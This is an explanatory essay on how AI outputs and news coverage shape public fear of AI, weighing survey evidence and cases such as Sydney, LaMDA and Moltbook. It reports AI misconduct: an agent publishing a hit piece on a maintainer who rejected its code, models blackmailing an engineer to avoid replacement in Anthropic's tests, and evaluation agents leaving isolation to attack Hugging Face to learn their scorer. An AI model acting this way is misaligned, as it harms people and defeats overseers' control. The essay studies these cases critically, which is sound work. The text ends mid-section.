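# How AI-Generated Content and Media Attention Shape Public Fear of AI

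## AI risk, AI-generated content and public perception: the basic ideas

Public fears about artificial intelligence (AI) range from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. Few people have experienced the larger dangers themselves, so most of what they believe about them comes from news reports, social media, films and other people. Since the chatbot ChatGPT was released in late 2022, AI systems have produced a growing share of this material. Some of the text, images, audio and video they generate then becomes the subject of stories about how dangerous the systems are.

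In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun offered a small change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. The account presented itself as an AI agent, a text-generating program set up to take actions through other software. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, declined the change because the project wants a human involved in new contributions. A post on the account's website then attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping. Reporters took up the story, but according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, nobody could tell from public information whether an agent had acted alone or a human had posed as one. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand. In the next instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on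 The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without instruction, 20 per cent that the operator directed it, and 5 per cent that a human wrote the post and there was no agent. These are guesses by the person the post attacked, but he gives his evidence for each.

### Existential risk and immediate harms

Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as fraud, bias, job loss and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that their survey respondents distinguished between the two. In a factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, ratings of existential dangers formed one group and ratings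 of immediate harms another.

In practice, immediate harms and existential risk are harder to separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can worsen dangers that have other causes. The Rathbun post is also hard to classify. Defamation is an immediate harm, but Shambaugh also presented the affair as a first case of an AI system pursuing unwanted aims outside a laboratory, which is the kind of behaviour that people worried about existential risk watch for.

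Experts disagree about the size of existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers, published in 2018, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent if AI reached human-level intelligence. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following month *Nature* responded with an editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged readers to stop talking about a future doomsday while AI poses risks today. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), it is still contested whether talk of future danger draws attention away from present harms.

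Experts disagree about the immediate harms too. Fraud leaves bank records and police reports, but there is no agreed figure for how many jobs AI has eliminated or how many votes AI-generated disinformation has changed.

### Three roles of AI-generated content

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a model produces wholly or largely by itself. People sometimes cite it in public debate as evidence about AI. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that Google's chatbot Gemini told a graduate student who was asking about the problems of ageing adults to please die. Google called the reply non-sensical, while the student's sister said she had never seen anything so malicious. They agreed on what Gemini had written but disagreed about what it showed. A threatening reply proves that a system can produce threats in some circumstances, but whether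 it indicates anything like a stable aim depends heavily on the input. Elicited outputs, which someone obtains with a prompt or test designed to draw out a certain kind of behaviour, therefore need particularly careful interpretation. Even the Rathbun agent, whose operator denied asking for an attack, ran on a file of written instructions to push back against bullying and never to stand down. The messages that AI agents exchanged during the attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 are difficult to interpret for the same reason, on a much larger scale.

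AI-generated content can also carry a warning that somebody wants to pass on. The technology site Ars Technica covered the Rathbun story with quotations in which Shambaugh seemed to warn that agents could research people and publish damaging stories about them at scale. Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, admitted in Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations, and the site withdrew the article. The fabricated warning happened to resemble what Shambaugh really thought. The origin of such a warning matters for honesty and attribution, but it tells a reader little about whether the warning is correct.

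People also encounter AI-generated content in everyday life, such as deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, recordings or videos of a person or event), mass-produced pictures, and machine-written articles and comments. Very few of these items make the news. Matplotlib's volunteers had been dealing with a stream of AI-generated code contributions well before one of them became a news story. In the comments on The Shamblog, one reader accused others of being AI agents advertising their own software, and another objected that there was no proof. Regular exposure to such material may affect what people think of AI even if they never see a message about AI.

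### Awareness, belief, worry and salience

"Public perception" is a loose term. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, though they mean different things. Research on fear needs to separate four things. Awareness is whether a person has heard of a danger. Belief is how likely they think the harm is. Worry is how much it troubles them. Salience is how important the issue is to them compared with others.

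Take an invented respondent, a 52-year-old nurse named Anna, and ask her about two dangers.

| | Question | Extinction caused by AI | Fraud with a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard about this? | Yes, often | Yes, often |
| Belief | How likely is it within ten years? | Very unlikely | Almost certain |
| Worry | How worried are you? | Very: it would kill her children | Hardly: she would hang up |
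| Salience | Which two or three problems should the government tackle first? | Does not name it | Does not name it |

Anna's answers are consistent. She worries about extinction because it would be terrible, although she thinks it improbable, and when nobody prompts her she talks about hospital staffing and rent. A poll with only the worry question would count her as frightened. A politician trying to learn what would decide her vote would learn more from the last row.

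Survey data also show only a weak link between how likely people think an AI scenario is and how risky they think it would be. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate 15 short scenarios each, from a pool of 71, for how likely they were within ten years and how risky they would be for the respondent personally. Across respondents, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.21, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no linear relation. The ratings therefore shared under 5 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). Rating risk is not quite the same as reporting worry, but it is closer to that than to estimating probability, so the weak correlation is a good reason to distrust any study that uses one of these measures as a substitute for another.

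In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They came to suspect that people were combining the probability of a harm and its size in one answer, so in later studies they asked about each separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) also measured likelihood and impact separately when it compared the views of 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters on 18 scenarios. Neither likelihood nor impact ratings measure salience.

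### Frames and agenda-setting

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message selects and stresses, such as danger, progress or blame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) lists four functions of frames: defining a problem, naming a cause, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. One message need not do all four. He illustrates framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Given a choice between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", which stresses deaths instead of lives saved, 22 per cent chose it.

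The Rathbun story can also be framed in different ways. Under a danger frame, the problem is software that attacks people, and the remedy is to limit what agents may do. Under a blame frame, the cause is an anonymous operator who left an agent running unsupervised for days on aggressive instructions, and the remedy is to make operators answer for their agents. Both versions fit the operator's own account. Campaigners take the choice of frame seriously. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long and that concern rises when messages stress jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, so they are interested in what moves an audience.

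Entman also uses the word salience, but for how prominent a piece of information is in a text. Salience in the sense of Anna's last answer belongs to agenda-setting, in which issues that get more coverage come to seem more important. McCombs and Shaw tested this during the 1968 US presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they measured how much space and time nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes gave to each issue. The correlation between media and voter emphasis was 0.967. That is extremely high, but there seem to have been only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and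 a high correlation is more likely with so few data points. Most later comparisons have found correlations of 0.5 or more.

Coverage can have this effect without changing anyone's opinion. After a month of front pages about AI, Anna might be exactly as worried as before and still add AI to her list.

### What a survey experiment adds to a poll

McCombs and Shaw said that their correlations did not prove the effect. Editors may follow their readers' interests, or editors and voters may both respond to the same events. McCombs and Shaw thought the first explanation unlikely in Chapel Hill because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others was based in the town, but the second remains possible.

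If a single poll finds that people who read many alarming stories about AI are more afraid of it, the poll can't show why. The stories may have frightened them, frightened people may look for such stories, or people whose jobs are at risk may both read more and fear more. The poll records only how many people gave each answer to one wording of a question on one day.

A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning messages at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in age, politics, occupation and prior fear. If one group's average answer is higher than chance would explain, the message must have caused the difference. Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about existential dangers, another read about immediate harms, another about benefits,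 and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups, so this is another case of AI-written warnings about AI. The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such dangers by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

These shifts are modest and come with caveats. Comparing people who read a warning with people who read nothing mixes the effect of the warning with the effect of reading about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI specialists, addresses this by giving some participants a magazine article about AI that never mentions existential risk. Testing many hypotheses also produces false positives. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all were false, about three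 or four would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. They therefore corrected for the number of tests, and one effect in the third study that had looked significant (P = 0.04) no longer did (P = 0.25). Finally, the participants were paid volunteers on an online platform who answered just after reading, so the results can't show the effect of two years of headlines.

Experiments are also in the minority. Nearly 60 per cent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys and 12.4 per cent on survey experiments, so most of the literature describes what people think about AI and explains much less about why they think it.

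### From a model's output to politics and back

Several groups usually shape a fear of AI. Someone turns a model's output into a message that makes a point. Newsrooms report some of these messages and ignore most. Readers, commentators and online platforms spread the reported ones, often in altered form, and audiences become more aware, more worried or neither. Politicians, companies and campaigners then act on what they think the public feels. As a result, AI developers face laws, gain or lose customers, and receive demands for tests, which produce new outputs.

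The Rathbun post went through the early stages within days. Shambaugh turned it into a warning about blackmail and reputation, and Willison (2026), a software blogger, shared it with his readers on 12 February. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's own post. Commenters aren't a representative sample of the public, but the pattern fits what Entman would predict about people who see only one of two competing frames.

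Knowing how a fear spread does not settle whether it is justified. Some critics quoted in *Big bang, low bar* say that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". Even if that were a fair description of the people who make the claims, it would not change the probability of extinction. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* warned against the opposite mistake of treating a gripping story as a likely one. Stories about superintelligent machines are easy to tell, the academic said, but that does not make them the greatest risk. If Shambaugh's 5 per cent possibility turned out to be true and a human had written the attack on him, the news stories would have been wrong about MJ Rathbun, but someone would still have to test an agent to find out whether one could do such a thing unsupervised.

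## Model outputs reported as evidence of danger

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. It continues an opening passage, called the prompt, one word at a time. It usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt produces different continuations each time. The prompt also sets the tone. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced the model GPT-2, describes it as "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it receives.

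### From a prompt to a headline

An output typically becomes a news story in five steps. A person writes a prompt or builds a test. The model produces many responses, most of them dull. Somebody picks the most striking one. That response then circulates without the prompt, the discarded responses or any background instructions. Finally, readers take the text as a statement of what the machine intends.

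Selection matters because a screenshot of a frightening answer doesn't show how many times someone asked the question. If a leading question gets a frightening answer one time in 50, someone who asks it 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and asking takes almost no effort.

People have long read minds into computer-generated text. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) recalls ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that dazzled users with talk-therapy conversation although it ran on simple rules. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named the tendency to see mental faculties in simple programs the "ELIZA effect". A sentence like "I want to be free" is especially likely to produce it. We normally take that sentence as a report about the speaker when a person says it, but when a language model produces it, it is at least a likely continuation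 of the preceding text, and the sentence alone can't show whether it is anything more.

### GPT-2 and the *Guardian*'s robot columnist

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. The company published sample texts, and its staff wrote the prompts and chose the samples by hand. It disclosed the selection in a footnote but called the samples "not too unrepresentative". Getting a good sample took a few tries, and about half of the outputs on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. The failures included passages about fires burning under water.

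The next day, the *Independent* published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). OpenAI's announcement does not use the phrase "too dangerous", and OpenAI had said it was not sure the decision was right. Cockburn's second paragraph gave the real concern, misuse by people, but the headline left this out and made the software sound dangerous in itself. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, later called the media reaction overblown and linked it to the Frankenstein narrative that often surrounds AI. It also reported that critics objected to OpenAI's self-promotion.

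OpenAI's worry was a forecast, so later events could test it. The company released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. After six months, it reported that it had spoken with more than five groups who had built their own copies of the model, and that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. When it released the full model after nine months, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse is reassuring about GPT-2, but it is weak evidence about later, better models.

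In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion piece by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) reports that the editor, Amana Fontanella-Khan, worked on it with Liam Porr, a computer science student. They asked GPT-3 for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI and supplied an introduction in which the machine promises not to destroy humanity. According to The Next Web (2020), the instructions also mentioned Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Porr generated eight essays, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking.

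In one passage of the published article, the AI narrator says it will not be able to avoid destroying humankind, because humans will program it to pursue misguided goals. Many readers took this as a revealing slip. But the prompt had already mentioned human extinction, and arguing against a charge usually requires stating it. The article was shared more than 46,000 times. The *Guardian* explained its method in a note at the end but did not publish the eight original outputs or its edits, so outsiders could not tell how much of the coherence came from GPT-3.

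Fontanella-Khan defended the editing by saying the paper does the same with human writers, and she thought the result represented the best GPT-3 could do. That is a fair defence of the piece as journalism, but the piece is weaker as evidence about the model, because merging the best parts of eight essays shows what the model can do at its best, not what it typically produces. Charlie Beckett, a media professor at the London School of Economics, liked the experiment but objected to the "tired cliché" of scary robots in the headline. He also found it odd that readers learned only at the end that humans had written the prompts and edited the text.

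### LaMDA and Sydney

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began talking to the company's chatbot system LaMDA in 2021 to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) made his claim public in the *Washington Post* in June 2022, and Lemoine posted a long interview online in which LaMDA called itself a person and compared being switched off to death. Newspapers around the world repeated the passage, and the *Guardian* likened it to a scene in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

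Lemoine and a collaborator wrote the prompts, and some were leading. Early in the interview, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. The interview also combined several chat sessions, and Lemoine acknowledged editing some of his own prompts, though not LaMDA's replies. He was therefore open about the method, and the context was lost mainly when others retold the story.

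Google said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's evidence and found that it did not support his claim. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it replied that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine said it told her what she wanted to hear because she had never treated it like a person. But if LaMDA says whatever its questioner seems to want, that is an equally strong reason to doubt Lemoine's own transcript. The writer Janelle Shane then interviewed GPT-3 as if it were a squirrel, and it readily described life as a squirrel.

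The transcript would have looked much the same whether or not LaMDA felt anything, so it can't count as evidence for sentience. This doesn't prove that LaMDA felt nothing. Google dismissed Lemoine in July 2022.

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a chatbot in its search engine Bing, internally code-named Sydney. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, the technology columnist Roose (2023) described a session with it that lasted about two hours. He introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the hidden part of a person, and asked the chatbot about its own. It replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. When he asked about extreme acts, it wrote about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, and a safety filter then deleted the message. Later it wrote that it loved Roose and urged him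 to leave his wife.

Roose asked for the shadow self, so those lines are a fairly clear case of elicited output. But he didn't ask for a declaration of love, and he tried several times to change the subject. That declaration embarrassed Microsoft, with good reason. The *New York Times* printed the whole transcript, so its readers, unlike readers of the *Guardian*'s robot column, could see what had been asked and in what order.

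Microsoft did not dispute the conversation. It said that long sessions could confuse the model, and within days it limited chats to five turns each. According to the company, only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 messages or more. Other users had received hostile replies without mentioning Jung. When Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's internal rules, asked what it thought of him, it told him he was a threat. Roose had therefore not invented the fault, but Sydney could search the web and write text, and had no means of stealing nuclear codes.

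### The blackmail test

Developers also deliberately look for alarming outputs, a practice called red-teaming. Testers write prompts or invent scenarios that they expect to bring out a model's worst behaviour, so that they find it before users do. Such a result shows that a behaviour is possible in certain conditions, but it is a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the testers chose those conditions to be extreme.

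In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Opus 4, describing the model's abilities and risks. One test cast the model as an assistant at a fictional company. It received emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The instructions also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and having the same values.

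The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and TechCrunch's described the model turning to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline. Both articles explained the scenario, but the headlines made blackmail sound habitual. Anthropic had written the emails and included the affair to test whether the model would use it as leverage. It had also designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail or accept its replacement. When it had more options, according to the system card, the model strongly preferred ethical means such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

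The result was still informative. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, and it did so in 84 per cent of runs, too often to be a rare output picked from many tries. In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. When the testers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goals and the company's, the blackmail almost disappeared. Varying the conditions in this way shows which of them matter, which interviews with LaMDA could not have shown.

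In some runs of the same follow-up, the model stated in its written reasoning whether it thought the situation was a test or real. It blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it stated that it was being tested, and in 55.1 per cent of those in which it stated that the situation was real. These figures undercut the sceptical explanation that the model was simply playing along with an obvious fiction. But the model's stated belief is also generated text, and the runs in which it suspects a test may differ from the others in other ways, so the figures don't show that the model would behave worse in real deployment. Anthropic said that it had seen no such behaviour in actual use.

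Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and saw too many human traits in their animals. They called for better experiments, with clear hypotheses and proper controls. The blackmail test is stronger in this respect than a single transcript, but a model that completes a story full of heavy hints may still be doing something different from a model that protects itself.

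### Moltbook

The next case seemed to involve no human tester. Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. They debated their own consciousness, founded a joke religion called Crustafarianism and drafted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Screenshots spread quickly on social media. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would escape human control.

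*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects the early findings on who wrote the Moltbook posts. The security firm Wiz found from an open database that about 17,000 human accounts ran the claimed 1.5 million agents. 404 Media found that the same weakness let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that itself warns of existential risk, found that several of the most viral screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

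Li then tried to measure how much of the posting humans had influenced. Agents on Moltbook ran on software with a "heartbeat", which wakes them every four hours or more to read the site and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while human instructions would make the intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, which gives a coefficient of about 0.18. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 15 and 0.5 hours also average 4, but their coefficient is about 1.6. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced.

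Li could classify 9,838 agents with at least five posts, fewer than a fifth of the 55,932 in the data. The method classified 15.3 per cent of them as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as in between. It can't distinguish a human who typed a post from a human who told an agent what to write about.

Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had gone viral.

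| Theme | First account's timing | Share of posts before and after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% → 4.0% |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% → 0.18% |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) | 0.43% → 0.06% |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 17.2% → 4.4% |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 0.75% → 0.48% |

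None began with a clearly autonomous agent. The talk of "my human" came from the platform's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The shutdown was a security closure of about 44 hours, after which every agent's operator had to log it in again. Li interprets the declines as a sign that the themes had depended on human effort.

This is the best available evidence on Moltbook, and the press mostly had nothing like it when it ran the story, but it is weaker than Li's title suggests. The manifestos against humanity matter most for public fear, but the timing evidence on them is unclear because the first account fell in the middle range. The case for human origin rests on the drop after the shutdown, but a theme can also fade because people and programs move on to something else. Irregular timing may also have technical causes. Li found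 no relation between the timing labels and either promotional wording or the owners' profiles, so the method depends heavily on the shutdown as its test. The paper gives contradictory accounts of which agents returned first after the shutdown. In one passage, the human-operated agents return first, with irregular timing in 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours. Another passage attributes a surge of autonomous accounts over the following days to heartbeat-driven agents that came back before the humans did.

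*Let There Be Claws* (2026), a network analysis of the same site, concludes more cautiously that public traces alone cannot show how much of the activity came from human prompting and how much from agent autonomy. Either way, the headlines about a society of machines plotting against people went well beyond the evidence. Even before the shutdown, about one in 230 posts was hostile to humans.

### The Hugging Face break-in

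Between 11 and 13 July 2026 somebody broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried it out during an evaluation of hacking skills. OpenAI's staff had prompted the agents in the sense that they set the tasks and the scoring, but nobody had planned this attack. It was not a staged demonstration, since OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only after Hugging Face had gone public.

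On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published what it called a brief independent investigation, and OpenAI released a technical report. According to METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. The news agency AFP ran the headline "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report". Unlike many headlines about scheming AI, it was close to what the investigators had found.

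Selection still matters here, because the eeriest 20 of 70,000 messages will sound like a conspiracy whatever the rest contain. METR looked at behaviour and reasoning together and concluded that the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than by a wish to steal the answers. "Motivated" can imply too much when applied to software, but here investigators could compare what the agents wrote with what they did, which nobody could do with LaMDA's stated fear of death or Sydney's talk of a virus.

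METR's interpretation is that agents trying to earn a score broke into an outside company's systems to learn about the scoring. This is less dramatic than a revolt and does not require the agents to hate people, but it is not reassuring.

The three kinds of evidence in these cases differ in strength. A staged conversation such as Lemoine's shows that a model can produce a certain kind of text, and little else. A stress test such as Anthropic's shows how often something happens under conditions that others can read, repeat and change. An unplanned event such as the break-in is the strongest proof that the danger isn't just a product of the test scenario, because it happened in the world and had a real victim. Stress tests are better for finding causes, because nobody can rerun the events of July 2026 with one condition changed. Moltbook is the hardest to classify because it looked like an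 unplanned event, but people the audience couldn't see probably staged much of it.

### The denominator problem

News stories normally report alarming replies without the total number of replies, so nobody can work out how often the alarming ones occur. If one chat in 10,000 produces an alarming reply, 10 million chats produce about 1,000 genuine examples, enough to report more than two a day for a year. The same 1,000 replies could also come from systems that produce alarming replies at very different rates.

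| Chats | Rate of alarming replies | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

The product in the first row is 10,000 times worse than the one in the last row, but a newspaper would receive similar reports about both. Growth also distorts public perception. If a company halves the rate of alarming replies while the number of chats grows tenfold, the number of alarming replies increases fivefold, so the system seems to the public to be getting worse even though each chat is getting safer.

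The usual answer to this argument is that a rare behaviour still matters if the harm is severe, and I think this is right as far as it goes. A rude or creepy reply once in 10,000 chats is a nuisance. A medicine that killed one patient in 10,000 would kill 1,000 people if 10 million took it, and the 9,999 unharmed patients for each death would not excuse it. The total harm matters, which is the rate multiplied by the number of uses and the damage each time. Sydney's threats did almost no damage because Sydney could do so little, but the same text from an agent with passwords and the ability to send emails would be more dangerous.

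Rare behaviour is also hard to find by ordinary testing. If a developer samples 10,000 normal chats and sees nothing alarming, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of alarming chats is below 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 3,000 in 10 million. This is the main justification for stress tests, in which testers create the rare situation because they can't wait for it to come up by chance.

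The 84 per cent rate in the blackmail test applies to a situation in which the model faces replacement, holds a secret about the person responsible and has no other way to avoid being replaced. Estimating the number of real cases also requires knowing how often that situation arises. If it arose once in a million deployments, 10 million deployments would contain ten such situations and, at 84 per cent, about eight blackmail attempts. Nobody knows the real frequency, and it will probably change as companies give agents more access to their email and files.

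This arithmetic treats chats as independent of one another. That is reasonable for millions of people who each talk to a chatbot at home, but not for agents that read one another's messages. If each of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluation had independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of joining an attack, the expected number of attackers would have been 0.12. About 700 joined. Either the rate under those conditions was enormously higher, or the agents influenced one another, or both. The denominator argument is therefore a good reason to dismiss a single creepy chat, but not the behavior of a network of agents.

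### Does human-like wording make readers more afraid?

Critics often blame the language of the reports for the last of the five steps, in which people read text as intention. Journalists write that a model "wants", "threatens" or "decides". If this wording causes the fear, plainer wording would reduce it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Anthropomorphic language attributes human abilities or traits to something that isn't human.

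The researchers recruited US residents without a computer science background through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, between January and May 2026. They kept 815 of 900 responses, excluding everyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading one packet of seven or eight pages. Two packets explained large language models and two explained recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The two packets on each topic presented the same facts in different wording. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

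A fifth packet, called Doomsday, went to 97 participants. It contained unedited excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article on warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's article about the blackmail tests. Hou and colleagues included it to check whether one reading session could change anyone's mind at all.

The table gives the average change from before to after reading on three of the 13 outcomes, in points on five-point scales.

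| | Language models, human-like wording | Language models, plain wording | Recommenders, human-like wording | Recommenders, plain wording | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

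The wording made almost no difference. Averaged over both technologies, human-like wording shifted each of these three answers by about 0.03 points relative to plain wording. Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and treated values between one third and 3 as inconclusive. On 12 of the 13 outcomes, the pooled data favoured no effect by factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The result was inconclusive only for whether AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. That result came from the language-model packets alone, in which the share who expected it rose by 4 percentage points with human-like wording and fell by 1 with plain wording.

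People who read the doomsday material changed some of their views. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their view of AI's effect on society had shifted than if it had not, and about 37 times more likely if their confidence in safety testing had shifted. The data favoured no change in their answers about whether the user or the developer is responsible for harm, or about AI replacing human workers.

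In the row on losing control, agreement fell in every group, even after the Doomsday packet, because the questions changed. Before reading, participants saw mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they saw stronger ones that fewer people agree with, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers and found the result inconclusive. Agreement in the other four groups fell by 0.54 points on average, and compared with them, the Doomsday readers ended up about 0.4 points more worried than expected. This is a rough calculation from the published averages, not a statistical test, but it suggests that the packet also raised fear of losing control.

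Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that Doomsday readers used more human-like language afterwards, but the printed Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own standard. The figure may be a misprint for 2,671.

The experiment has limits that matter for the seven cases. As in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants answered right after reading, so it did not measure the effect of years of exposure, and the sample was younger than the population. More importantly, the four main packets were neutral explainers. The experiment did not compare two versions of the same alarming incident, one in which Claude "threatened" an engineer and another in which the model "produced a threatening email". The null result may not carry over to such stories, because their news value depends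 mostly on the verb.

If it carries over, editors who replace "blackmails" with "outputs a blackmail message" will change little, and the facts they include will matter more. For the Claude test, those facts, only some of which make the story less frightening, are that Anthropic wrote the emails, that the scenario left the model two options, and that the model took the worse one in 84 per cent of runs.

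## Warnings about AI that AI helped to write

People also use language models to write warnings about AI, and readers may not know that a model was involved. The best-known example is "Something Big Is Happening", an essay of almost 5,000 words that Matt Shumer posted on X on 10 February 2026. Shumer is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant called HyperWrite.

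### The essay and its spread

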